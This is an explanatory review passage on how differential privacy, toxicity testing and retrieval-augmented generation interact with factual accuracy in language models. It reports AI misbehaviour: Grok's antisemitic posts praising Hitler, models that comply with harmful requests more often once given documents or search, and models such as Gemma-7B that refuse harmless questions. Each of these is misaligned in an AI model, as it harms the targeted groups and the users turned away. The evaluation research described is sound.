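Fine-tuning adds a little knowledge to a model that already has a lot. To study the effect of using DP for all the training, Ramesh and colleagues tested VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with DP at ε = 2. They compared it with Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size but was trained without DP, and with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model.

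| Articles | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Science | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Older Wikipedia articles | 26.6% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was trained with strict privacy, and its training data probably included the science articles. GPT-2 XL predates those articles and never saw them, yet the two models' science scores do not differ significantly (p = 0.752).

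Neither comparison isolates the effect of differential privacy. Gemma 3 had a different mix of training data from VaultGemma, and Gemma 2 2B had the same mix but is twice as large. Gemma 2 2B scored 50.3% on science, and both models beat VaultGemma there by about 11 points, so differential privacy is still the most plausible explanation for most of the gap.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy (DP) did much less damage to what a model already knew. On 250 articles from GPT-J's original training data, the versions fine-tuned with and without DP differed only marginally. A developer can therefore train a model on public text without DP and use DP only for sensitive records. The model then mainly has trouble learning facts from those records, many of which the developer doesn't want it to repeat anyway.

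### Why the noise produces false claims

DP protects rare records whether or not their content is private. A patient's diagnosis and the release date of an obscure piece of software may each appear in only one document, and DP makes both harder to learn by limiting each document's influence. Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, in 15 passes through the data. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The thresholds depend on this small experiment, but DP should make rare facts harder to learn in other settings too.

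When the DP models hadn't learned a fact, they usually generated something in its place rather than leaving it out, because noise spreads probability over more possible next words. Ramesh and colleagues measure this spread as an effective number of choices, e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the model's prediction. If a model gives the right year a probability of 90% and two wrong years 5% each, the effective number is about 1.5. If the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, it is about 2.8, and a model that samples from them is wrong half the time.

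Flatter probabilities don't always cause errors. In the second case the right year is still the most likely choice, so a model that always takes the top choice gets it right. This seems to be roughly what happened with older knowledge, where the noise also flattened the predictions but left the order of the candidates largely intact. On the new articles the order changed more, and wrong words could become more likely than right ones.

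DP also made models repeat some false claims more often. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system for designing algorithms, the DP models repeatedly described a video game. On science topics, the share of unsupported claims that appeared in at least two texts rose from 23% without DP to 28% at ε = 8. Semantic entropy is poor at catching repeated errors, so it may work somewhat less well on DP models. But most unsupported claims still appeared only once.

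Developers often judge DP models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The DP models frequently had better perplexity than the ordinary model but made more false claims, and a developer who relied on perplexity would miss this increase. Factuality evaluation is therefore a useful check on DP models, even though it doesn't measure privacy.

### Can abstention avoid the conflict?

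If a differentially private model answered "I don't know" where it now invents something, private training would leave it with less knowledge but wouldn't add false statements. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect that training a model to express uncertainty or refuse would reduce the conflict between privacy and accuracy without removing it. Such training need not weaken the privacy guarantee, which holds through any later processing that doesn't use the private data again. A developer could therefore use public questions to teach the model to abstain after the private training is finished.

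Differential privacy (DP) makes a model less certain even about things it still gets right, so a confidence threshold chosen for an ordinary model would make a DP model decline too many questions. The developer would have to choose a new threshold by testing the DP model itself.

Training a model to answer only when it is confident does little to protect true private facts, because a model is most confident about what it has learned well. Suppose strangers ask a model for 100 people's home addresses. It has memorized ten and makes up the other 90. After this training, it gives the ten real addresses and declines to give the rest. The error rate falls from 90% to zero, and 90 households no longer risk a visit meant for someone else. But the same ten people still lose their privacy, and the strangers can now be sure that the addresses are real.

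To protect those ten people, a model has to refuse based on the question, regardless of what information it has learned. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private information such as home addresses, even when it was available online. According to an internal evaluation, this worked in 98% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4, but OpenAI provided nothing to corroborate these results. The categories of information covered were also narrower than the law's. OpenAI had no figures for opinions or rumors about people, so a model could pass the test on addresses and still generate text accusing a private person of murder.

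A broader rule against discussing private people would have blocked the entire answer about Holmen, including both the invented crime and the real details about his family. But it is hard to decide who is private. The model would have to distinguish Holmen from a politician with a similar name, and a patient may have good reason to ask about a doctor who is hardly known outside one town. The regulators point out that false statements about professionals such as physicians can also do harm, so if the rule allowed answers about them, those answers would still need to be accurate.

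OpenAI also keeps a blocklist, which prevents a person's details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers after that person complains. It works for both true and false details, but it takes effect after the harm has occurred and requires OpenAI to verify who the person is. Someone with a common name may be unable to prove that the information is about them. For public figures, OpenAI has developed a way to block single details, so it can block a politician's home address without blocking their voting record.

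OpenAI has promised to test a rule under which its models refuse to give the name or birth date of a public figure's underage relatives, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The rule has nothing to do with accuracy, since it would apply even when the model can cite a current web page that contains the answer. To test it, OpenAI will need questions the model can answer correctly, and will have to count each correct answer as a failure.

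## Does a more accurate model produce less toxic text?

Toxicity tests usually ignore whether a text is true. Researchers run a model's output through a classifier, a program that scores how abusive a text seems, and an insult scores high whether or not it includes a false claim. A more accurate model would therefore produce less toxic text only if false claims and abuse tend to occur in the same sentences, or if whatever makes the model more accurate also makes it less abusive.

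### Measuring toxicity

The most widely used classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which gives a short text a score from 0 to 1. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used it to find out how readily models continue ordinary web text with abuse. Their test works like this:

1. Take 100,000 sentences from web pages, a quarter of them from each quarter of the toxicity scale.
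2. Cut each sentence in half and give the model the first half as a prompt.
3. Let the model write 25 short continuations of each prompt.
4. Score every continuation and keep the highest score for each prompt.
5. Average these highest scores over all prompts.

The result is the expected maximum toxicity. Here is an invented example with three prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score |
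|---|---|---|
| The new neighbors turned out to be | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The committee will meet again | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| He shouted at the referee that | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.70 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.50, while the average of all twelve scores is 0.25. If we used only the first two continuations of each prompt, the expected maximum would be 0.33. Two models are therefore comparable on this metric only if both write the same number of continuations per prompt.

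Gehman and colleagues also report how often a prompt yields at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. In the example, two of the three prompts do, though only two of the twelve continuations are toxic. For GPT-3 in 2020, 50% of the prompts that were not toxic themselves did. With 25 continuations per prompt, only about 2.7% of continuations would need to be toxic to produce that figure if they were spread evenly over those prompts, because 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ ≈ 0.5. The share would be higher if they were concentrated on certain prompts. The worst-case figures are useful to a company that fears even one racist reply, but they overstate how much abuse an ordinary user sees.

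ToxiGen covers subtler hostility. It contains up to 274,000 machine-generated statements, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). The statements mention 13 minority groups, and some are harmless while others are toxic without being openly abusive. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used ToxiGen to test what its models write and scored the output with a classifier made for the purpose. Other researchers show a model the statements and ask which ones are hateful. That tests whether the model recognizes hate, but a model that does may still write it on request.

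### What the classifiers get wrong

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it names an identity. Perspective also tends to flag slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself, and counterspeech (text that argues against hate). But it misses hate that relies on background knowledge and detects antisemitism only at a very basic level.

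These mistakes can make an accurate model look more toxic than an inaccurate one. A model that debunks an antisemitic myth usually has to repeat the myth, which may raise its toxicity score. A politely worded denial of the Holocaust may get a low score. A factuality check would pass the debunking and flag the denial.

Perspective also scores each text without its context. *FFT* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Yes, it's common sense" when someone asks whether disabled people are a burden on the world. The reply looks harmless without the question. Cui and colleagues scored replies with Perspective alone, then had GPT-4 judge them together with the questions. The basic Llama2-7B model's score fell from 0.72 to 0.12, where 1 means no toxicity. The change of judge may explain part of that drop, but other models' scores fell much less.

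Researchers disagree even about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the texts are toxic. There, texts that score 0.9 include nine toxic ones for every harmless one. If only 2% of a model's texts are toxic, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 49 to 1. The odds that a text with the same score is toxic would then drop to 9 to 49, which is a probability of about 16%.

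Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 models on another toxicity benchmark changed. A developer who compared an old score with a new one could have reported a drop in toxicity even if the model's text was the same.

Perspective is still in service in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day and offers users no direct help in moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will still be able to study how it scored text. But nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's output, so comparing new models with older ones will require rescoring the older models' output with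 a different classifier.

### Where falsehood and abuse overlap

Holocaust denial and invented claims that a minority spreads a disease are both false and demeaning. Blocking false claims would stop them even when a model phrases them politely. This is the strongest argument for using factuality checks against toxic output, because toxicity classifiers are weakest at detecting polite falsehoods about groups.

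Most insults and threats make no factual claim to check. "You people disgust me," for example, describes a feeling. True statistics can also demean people. Suppose a user asks for a post arguing that an immigrant group doesn't belong in the country. The model quotes accurate arrest figures, each of which passes a claim-by-claim check, but leaves out that the group is much younger than the rest of the population and that young people everywhere are arrested more often.

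The two harms also share some sources. Gehman and colleagues found that, among news sites in a large collection of web text, those rated less reliable tended to have a higher share of toxic articles (rank correlation −0.35). Removing unreliable sites from the training data may therefore reduce both harms a little.

But imitating reliable text doesn't by itself make a model safe. One of the models tested, CTRL, accepts a code that makes it write like Wikipedia. This made its output much less toxic when it had no prompt. When it continued non-toxic prompts, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.49, only slightly lower than the 0.52 it reached when imitating general web text.

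Measures that targeted toxicity directly, without checking whether the text was true, reduced it more. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. Further training on documents that Perspective rated as non-toxic reduced this to 23%. Banning a list of swear words and slurs reduced it only to 43%, since a model can write abusive text without them.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

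On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in posts on the social network X. A few days earlier, xAI had instructed it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

Grok's posts show that a fact-checker can judge little of such text. Most of the quotations below come from PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). The phrase "every damn time", used about surnames, comes from Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, and "Jewish executives" comes from Ha (2025), *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*.

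| What Grok posted | Could a factuality check judge it? |
|---|---|
| Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively" | Only the implied claim that there is a pattern, and only if the checker works out what the pattern is |
| Hitler "would have called it out and crushed it" | No. This is praise in the form of a guess about what he would have done. |
| "MechaHitler", as a name for itself | No |
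| The "white man" stands for "innovation, grit and not bending to PC nonsense" | No. This is an opinion. |
| "Every damn time", about Jewish surnames | Yes, if the checker recognizes the phrase as a claim that Jews are always to blame, which is false |
| Criticism of Hollywood's "Jewish executives" | Partly. A checker can look up who runs a studio, but the answer may be correct, and the hostility lies in bringing up their religion. |

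A checker that took each sentence literally would probably have passed nearly all of this. A hate speech classifier could have flagged the praise of Hitler without settling any question of fact. xAI deleted the posts and for a time let Grok reply only with images. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company described itself as "training only truth-seeking", but also said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

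*Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes an apology that blames the posts on an update to code outside the language model. The update was active for 16 hours. If that explanation is right, a test of the underlying model's knowledge would have given the same score on the day Grok praised Hitler as on the day before.

Musk also blamed the model itself. Maginative reports that after hours of trying to solve the problem with instructions, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two explanations are compatible, because a model can learn hateful text in training and produce it only when its instructions encourage it to. Removing that text from the training data would help, but teaching the model more facts wouldn't remove what it had learned from the hateful text.

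### Do accurate models score better on toxicity?

Even if few sentences are both false and abusive, the same models could still do well on both kinds of test, for instance because careful developers work on both problems. The usual evidence against this comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, who examined whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They proceeded in three steps:

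1. They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as math, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They combined the 12 results into one capability score, using the weighting that best captures how the models differ. This score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

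In 2024, the correlation between a model's general capability and its benchmark score was 81.2% for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and 30.7% for ToxiGen. More capable models were usually better at avoiding common misconceptions, but capability was only weakly related to ToxiGen results. This suggests that general training improves truthfulness, while toxicity depends more on other choices, such as whether the developer also trains the model on people's preferences.

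But neither figure compares TruthfulQA with ToxiGen. If two tests have correlations a and b with a third measure, their correlation with each other must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.812 and b = 0.307, the correlation could be anywhere between −0.31 and 0.80. The most truthful models could have been somewhat worse than average on ToxiGen or among the best. The ToxiGen figure of 0.307 is also uncertain because it comes from only 26 models. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.62, and even that is probably too narrow because eight of the models belong to the same family, Qwen1.5.

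The contrast also depends on the format of the truthfulness test. When the chat models answered the TruthfulQA questions in their own words, the correlation between capability and truthful answers was 32.8%, almost the same as for ToxiGen. A model can avoid falsehoods by saying "I have no comment", which takes little ability. When an answer had to be informative as well as true, the correlation was 72.9%. Capability therefore helps a model give correct information, but it matters much less for avoiding falsehoods, which is what protects people from defamation.

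Ren and colleagues ran most of their tests with lm-eval-harness, a software package whose ToxiGen task asks a model to judge whether a statement is hateful. If their ToxiGen figure comes from that task, it measures how well models recognize toxic text, not whether they write it. Their results for HarmBench, which asks models to do harmful things, are more relevant to writing. The correlation between capability and resisting requests for harassment was −15.8%, and −34.1% when the requests included tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The more capable chat models were slightly better at ToxiGen but, if anything, more likely to comply with requests for harassment.

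### Comparing the two scores directly

Cui and colleagues tested nine models for both factuality and toxicity. The factuality questions contain common misconceptions or ask about invented people and events, and a model does well if it objects. The toxicity test used 526 provocative questions with instructions designed to get around safeguards. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Model | Trained on human preferences | Factuality | Absence of toxicity |
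|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat-13B | Yes | 0.550 | 0.807 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.548 | 0.722 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | Yes | 0.547 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.540 | 0.759 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | Yes | 0.402 | 0.838 |
| Vicuna-13B | No | 0.249 | 0.516 |
| Vicuna-7B | No | 0.143 | 0.448 |
| Llama2-13B | No | 0.132 | 0.573 |
| Llama2-7B | No | 0.102 | 0.418 |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the columns is 0.72, with more accurate models tending to be less toxic. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the five models with preference training and the four without. Among the five, the correlation is −0.4. This isn't evidence that factuality and low toxicity conflict, because four of the five are practically tied on factuality and the negative figure depends largely on Llama2-chat-7B, the least toxic and least factual of the group. Still, a developer choosing among these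 five could not have used the factuality score to find the least toxic one.

A model that tends to object also scores better on both tests. In the true-or-false part of the factuality test, every statement is false, so a model that always answered "no" would get full marks. Cui and colleagues attribute the Llama chat models' good factuality results to their tendency to object to questions. A model that often objects will also write less abuse on request, even if it has no more factual knowledge than other models.

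*Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias* (Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues, 2024) found that Mistral, a small open model, did well on hallucination but badly on toxicity. The hallucination test mixes math problems that a model can solve with questions it can't answer without the web, and the model has to tell them apart. Mistral scored 0.76. Llama 2 and Gemma scored 0.55, no better than a model that labels every question solvable.

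To test for toxicity, Nadeau and colleagues told the models to paraphrase or otherwise rework a sentence, or to refuse if it was toxic. On paraphrasing, Llama 2 scored 0.54, Gemma 0.48 and Mistral only 0.19. Mistral's developer had said the model had no moderation mechanism, which is a simpler explanation for its low score than any link between accuracy and toxicity.

When the user complained about the first answer and asked again, Llama 2's score on correcting grammar fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while Mistral's rose from 0.34 to 0.36, making Mistral the better of the two. Refusing every sentence would have scored 0.60 on paraphrasing, more than any of the three open models. The scoring penalized refusals that used the wrong words, so part of Mistral's low score may reflect poor formatting. GPT-4 did best overall on every type of harm, which shows that one model can do well on both accuracy and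 toxicity but doesn't prove that its accuracy made it less toxic.

### Does the pattern hold for current models?

The models in these comparisons are far behind today's. Newer studies cover more models, but they mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how toxic its ordinary text is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying abilities explain 77% of the variation. One is strictness in refusing. Stricter models do well on HarmBench but also tend to reject harmless questions that sound dangerous. TruthfulQA belongs to a different ability, whose correlation with strictness is 0.01, so a model's TruthfulQA score is practically useless for predicting how strictly it refuses.

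This is better evidence than the two figures from Ren and colleagues, because it relates truthfulness to refusal directly and covers five times as many models. It doesn't show that truthfulness is entirely separate from harm, though. TruthfulQA shares its factor with Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline, so some kinds of caution do correlate with truthfulness. A newer test such as SimpleQA might also give a different result, because TruthfulQA's questions have appeared in training data.

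*aiXamine* (2026) compares models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy, and the leader varies by aspect: Claude 3.5 scores highest for safety alignment, Gemma4-31B for fairness and bias, and GPT-4o for privacy. Models that better resist attempts to get around their safeguards also tend to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39 between the two scores). A developer can therefore make a model look less toxic by having it refuse more often, but it would then also turn away some users who asked for nothing offensive.

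A single toxicity score may not be enough to rank current models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts from five popular safety benchmarks and scored the answers to each set of prompts with all five benchmarks' methods, giving 25 combinations. The choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts did. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on hate or privacy, where much depends on context. When two hate tests rank models differently, a factuality ranking can match at most one of them. A developer who wants to know whether a more accurate model is also less hateful should therefore run several hate tests on the old and new models, using the same scoring methods for both, and read some of the answers that the methods score differently.

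## What else changes when a model is given documents to make its answers accurate?

A developer who wants fewer factual errors can leave the model as it is and add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as many legal research tools do. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on RAG and privacy, divide the process into three stages:

1. Before anyone asks anything, the system splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
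2. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and finds the passages with the most similar vectors.
3. The system puts those passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer using them and what it learned in training.

Some systems match words instead of vectors. A search agent decides whether to search, writes its own queries and can search several times before it answers.

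When the prompt contains the right passage, the model can answer from it instead of relying on what it retained from training, which may be incomplete or out of date. The developer can also update the documents without retraining the model, and users can check the source.

### How much accuracy improves

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers change quickly. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, so it failed on 42% fewer questions. All 13 models improved, though Gemma 4 31B gained only about two points.

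In the two best models, most of the remaining errors occurred after the search had found the right evidence, because other pages conflicted with it. In one example about the record for most Album of the Year awards, an outdated page has two people tied on four wins, and a newer page gives the record among artists only, so always trusting the newest page would produce a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 also did substantially worse with outside search tools than with its own.

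*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programming and asked them for cited answers to difficult legal, medical and research questions. With web search, the average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But Claude's rate rose slightly on programming, as did GPT-5.2's on legal questions.

Search was better at preventing invented references than at making models report their sources correctly. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, but the cited source still did not support 51.6% of the claims.

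### Harmful questions, with and without documents

A model that answers from an encyclopedia might seem at least as safe as one that answers from memory. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this with eleven models:

1. They collected 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests, in 16 categories that include malware, adult content and misinformation.
2. They put each question to each model without documents.
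3. They asked again with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and told the model to use only those.
4. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged every answer.

Eight of the eleven models tested became markedly less safe when given documents. For example, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Letting the models also use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

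An and colleagues then checked whether unsafe documents caused the unsafe answers. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if two classifiers agreed that at least one paragraph was unsafe. By that standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in each case.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
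| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents led to unsafe answers more often than safe ones did, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, 94.7% of questions had safe document sets, and 7.9% of those questions got unsafe answers. They account for about 7.5 percentage points of the overall unsafe-answer rate of 9.2%. A developer who blocked every answer based on an unsafe set would therefore remove less than a fifth of the unsafe answers.

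Safe documents did not make Gemma or Zephyr less safe, but neither is a good example to follow. Zephyr was already unsafe without documents. Gemma was bad at using documents, and refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the paragraphs it received contained the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example because it stayed about as safe as it was without documents and had the highest accuracy on the harmless questions.

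The documents also widened the range of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers, from seven of the 16 categories to all 16. Misinformation was one of the new categories. Giving a model documents to make it more factual can therefore make it more likely to write falsehoods on request.

### Why safe documents can lead to unsafe answers

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave after being given safe documents. In some, the model had repurposed harmless information. For example, one document explained why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech in favor of denial. In others, the model had added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

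A separate test with harmless questions confirms that models don't always follow that instruction. When the documents were irrelevant, Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, so it must have drawn on its training. But Llama-3-8B did so for only 0.3%, and its safety still declined sharply, so a general tendency to ignore the documents can't fully explain the decline in safety.

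An and colleagues suspect that the cause is safety training, which mostly teaches models to refuse questions that arrive without documents. Summarizing sources is a different task, and relevant, respectable sources may make a topic look harmless. Once the model starts to answer, it may draw on its own knowledge to be helpful. They present this explanation as a guess and leave the mechanism to future research.

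Llama Guard's developers trained it mainly to judge answers, so it is less reliable on documents. The researchers therefore added a second classifier and checked a sample by hand, but requiring both classifiers to agree may still have let some unsafe paragraphs count as safe. Researchers also disagree about what is unsafe. For example, the test counts some legal advice as a violation, but a tool that searches statutes is meant to answer legal questions.

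The models in the comparison also received new instructions along with the documents. The instructions are unlikely to explain all of the change, because even one document had an effect and more documents generally made the models' behavior worse.

### Tests on newer models

The models in that study are from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) repeated the experiment with five small open models and tighter control over the documents. The researchers used a language model to write 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer. They tested each model with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't include it, and with random harmless documents. This table shows how often the models answered the questions correctly.

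| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A factuality test would score the jump in the second column as a success because the answers are correct and agree with the source, even though a correct answer can itself be harmful here.

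Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers judge the answers, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. Documents that contained the answer again led to the highest rate of unsafe answers in every model. Documents on the same topic clearly raised the rate only for Qwen. Phi's rate rose slightly, and the other three models' rates stayed near or below where they were without documents. These results only partly support An and colleagues.

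The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. The newer test leaves out legal and medical advice and requests to write harmful content, so it includes nothing like the speech about climate change. Harmless documents may be more useful for writing propaganda than for answering a narrow technical question that they don't cover.

All five models were safest when given random documents, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the decline in safety. But in many of the refusals in that condition, the only reason given was that the documents lacked the information. A model that refuses for that reason may answer once a better search finds the information.

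Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that models complied more with harmful requests after opening a web page that warned against what the user had asked for. They scored answers to 320 harmful requests from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open models, the average was 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with a warning page and 1.72 with a page on an unrelated topic. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the warning page, which fits the explanation that relevant documents bring out what a model already knows.

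The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Warning pages raised the score by 0.07 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet and 0.09 for GPT-4, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these models is newer than 2025, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The effect may therefore be quite different in size in the leading models of late 2026.

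### Agents that decide when to search

The problem remains when an agent controls its own searches. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), access to Wikipedia raised the average quality of Llama 3.2's factual answers from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. But the model's refusal rate fell from 98% to 86% on one set of harmful requests and from 80% to 50% on a set of prompts about social bias. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 96% to 85%.

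Telling the models to consider safety before searching and answering had mixed results. With Wikipedia as the source, these instructions restored Llama's refusal rate on those harmful requests to 97% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's further, to 76%. A developer can't assume that instructions that help one model will help another.

Training works better, at least on a small scale. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of Qwen-2.5-7B on 313 harmful requests and 500 trivia questions.

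| Version | Harmful answers | Trivia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Always searches once | 51.0% | 48.8% |
| Agent that decides when to search | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Agent trained for accuracy | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Agent trained for accuracy and safety | 0.2% | 54.9% |

Training the agent for accuracy alone made it more accurate but also more harmful. Training for the last version rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions, safe and helpful replies to harmful requests, and harmless search queries. That version was just as accurate and almost never gave a harmful answer, so searching doesn't have to make an agent more harmful.

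Part of the improvement came from searching less. The agent trained for accuracy searched on 68.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 4.9% for the agent trained for both goals. Removing unsafe documents from the accuracy-trained agent's search results reduced harmful answers only from 36.3% to 35.2%.

The method worked less well on a smaller, three-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the requests. Zhan and colleagues didn't train larger models. Their agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the open web contains more dangerous material and the false stories that chatbots pick up and repeat.

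### Private information in the documents

Retrieval changes where a privacy leak can come from. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that attackers can get a RAG system to reveal its private documents, but also that retrieval can reduce leakage of the model's training data, which memorization tests measure. This is possibly because a model that is given passages relies less on its memory. If so, the protection is incomplete, since models sometimes use their own knowledge even when told not to.

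Bodea and colleagues' review of research up to July 2025 describes how information can also leak from the stored documents, the passages that the search selects, or what users type into the system. An attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular person's record is in the collection. If the collection belongs to an addiction clinic, that would reveal that the person is a patient, even if the system never quoted their file.

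The right protection depends on where the leak starts. A hospital could delete patients' names before indexing its records, but then doctors couldn't search by name. If they need to, the hospital has to protect the names later, for example by removing them from the retrieved passages before they reach the model. Bodea and colleagues found that few papers state exactly which kind of leak their methods are meant to prevent, and that many proposed protections are still immature. A developer therefore has reason to be wary of a product advertised as "private RAG" without a statement of which leak it prevents.

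Giving a model a public collection such as an encyclopedia probably reduces privacy risk overall, because the documents contain few secrets and the model may reveal less of its training data. The open web is riskier. A model that never memorized a woman's address may now find it on a public page that few people would have found, such as an old club newsletter, and present it with a correct citation.

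The risks of giving a model a private collection of documents outweigh the benefits unless the system controls who can see what. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant why a colleague missed a meeting. The search finds the colleague's sick note, and the model reports the diagnosis. A factuality check would pass this answer. The company can prevent the leak by searching only the documents the employee is allowed to read.

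That judgment assumes the company would otherwise keep the private records away from the model altogether. If it would otherwise train the model on them, retrieval may be the safer choice. The company can delete a document from the collection or limit which employees see it, and both are much harder once a model has learned the document's contents. Retrieval also avoids the loss of accuracy that differential privacy can cause.

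### Which tests to repeat

Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that safety results from a model tested without retrieval don't carry over to a system that uses it. In their test, Qwen ranked third of five models for safety without documents, and last when it was given documents that contained the answer or were on the same topic. A developer who adds retrieval should therefore repeat the safety tests on the complete system.

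| Test | What to add once the system retrieves documents |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Questions on which sources conflict or are out of date, and a check that each cited source supports the claim |
| Harmful requests | The same requests with no documents, unrelated documents, related documents and documents that contain the answer |
| Harmless requests | A count of refusals when the documents do contain the answer, to catch models like Gemma-7B |
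| Toxicity and bias | Prompts that lead the search to hostile or one-sided pages |
| Privacy | Attempts to extract stored documents and training data, and the same questions from accounts with different permissions |

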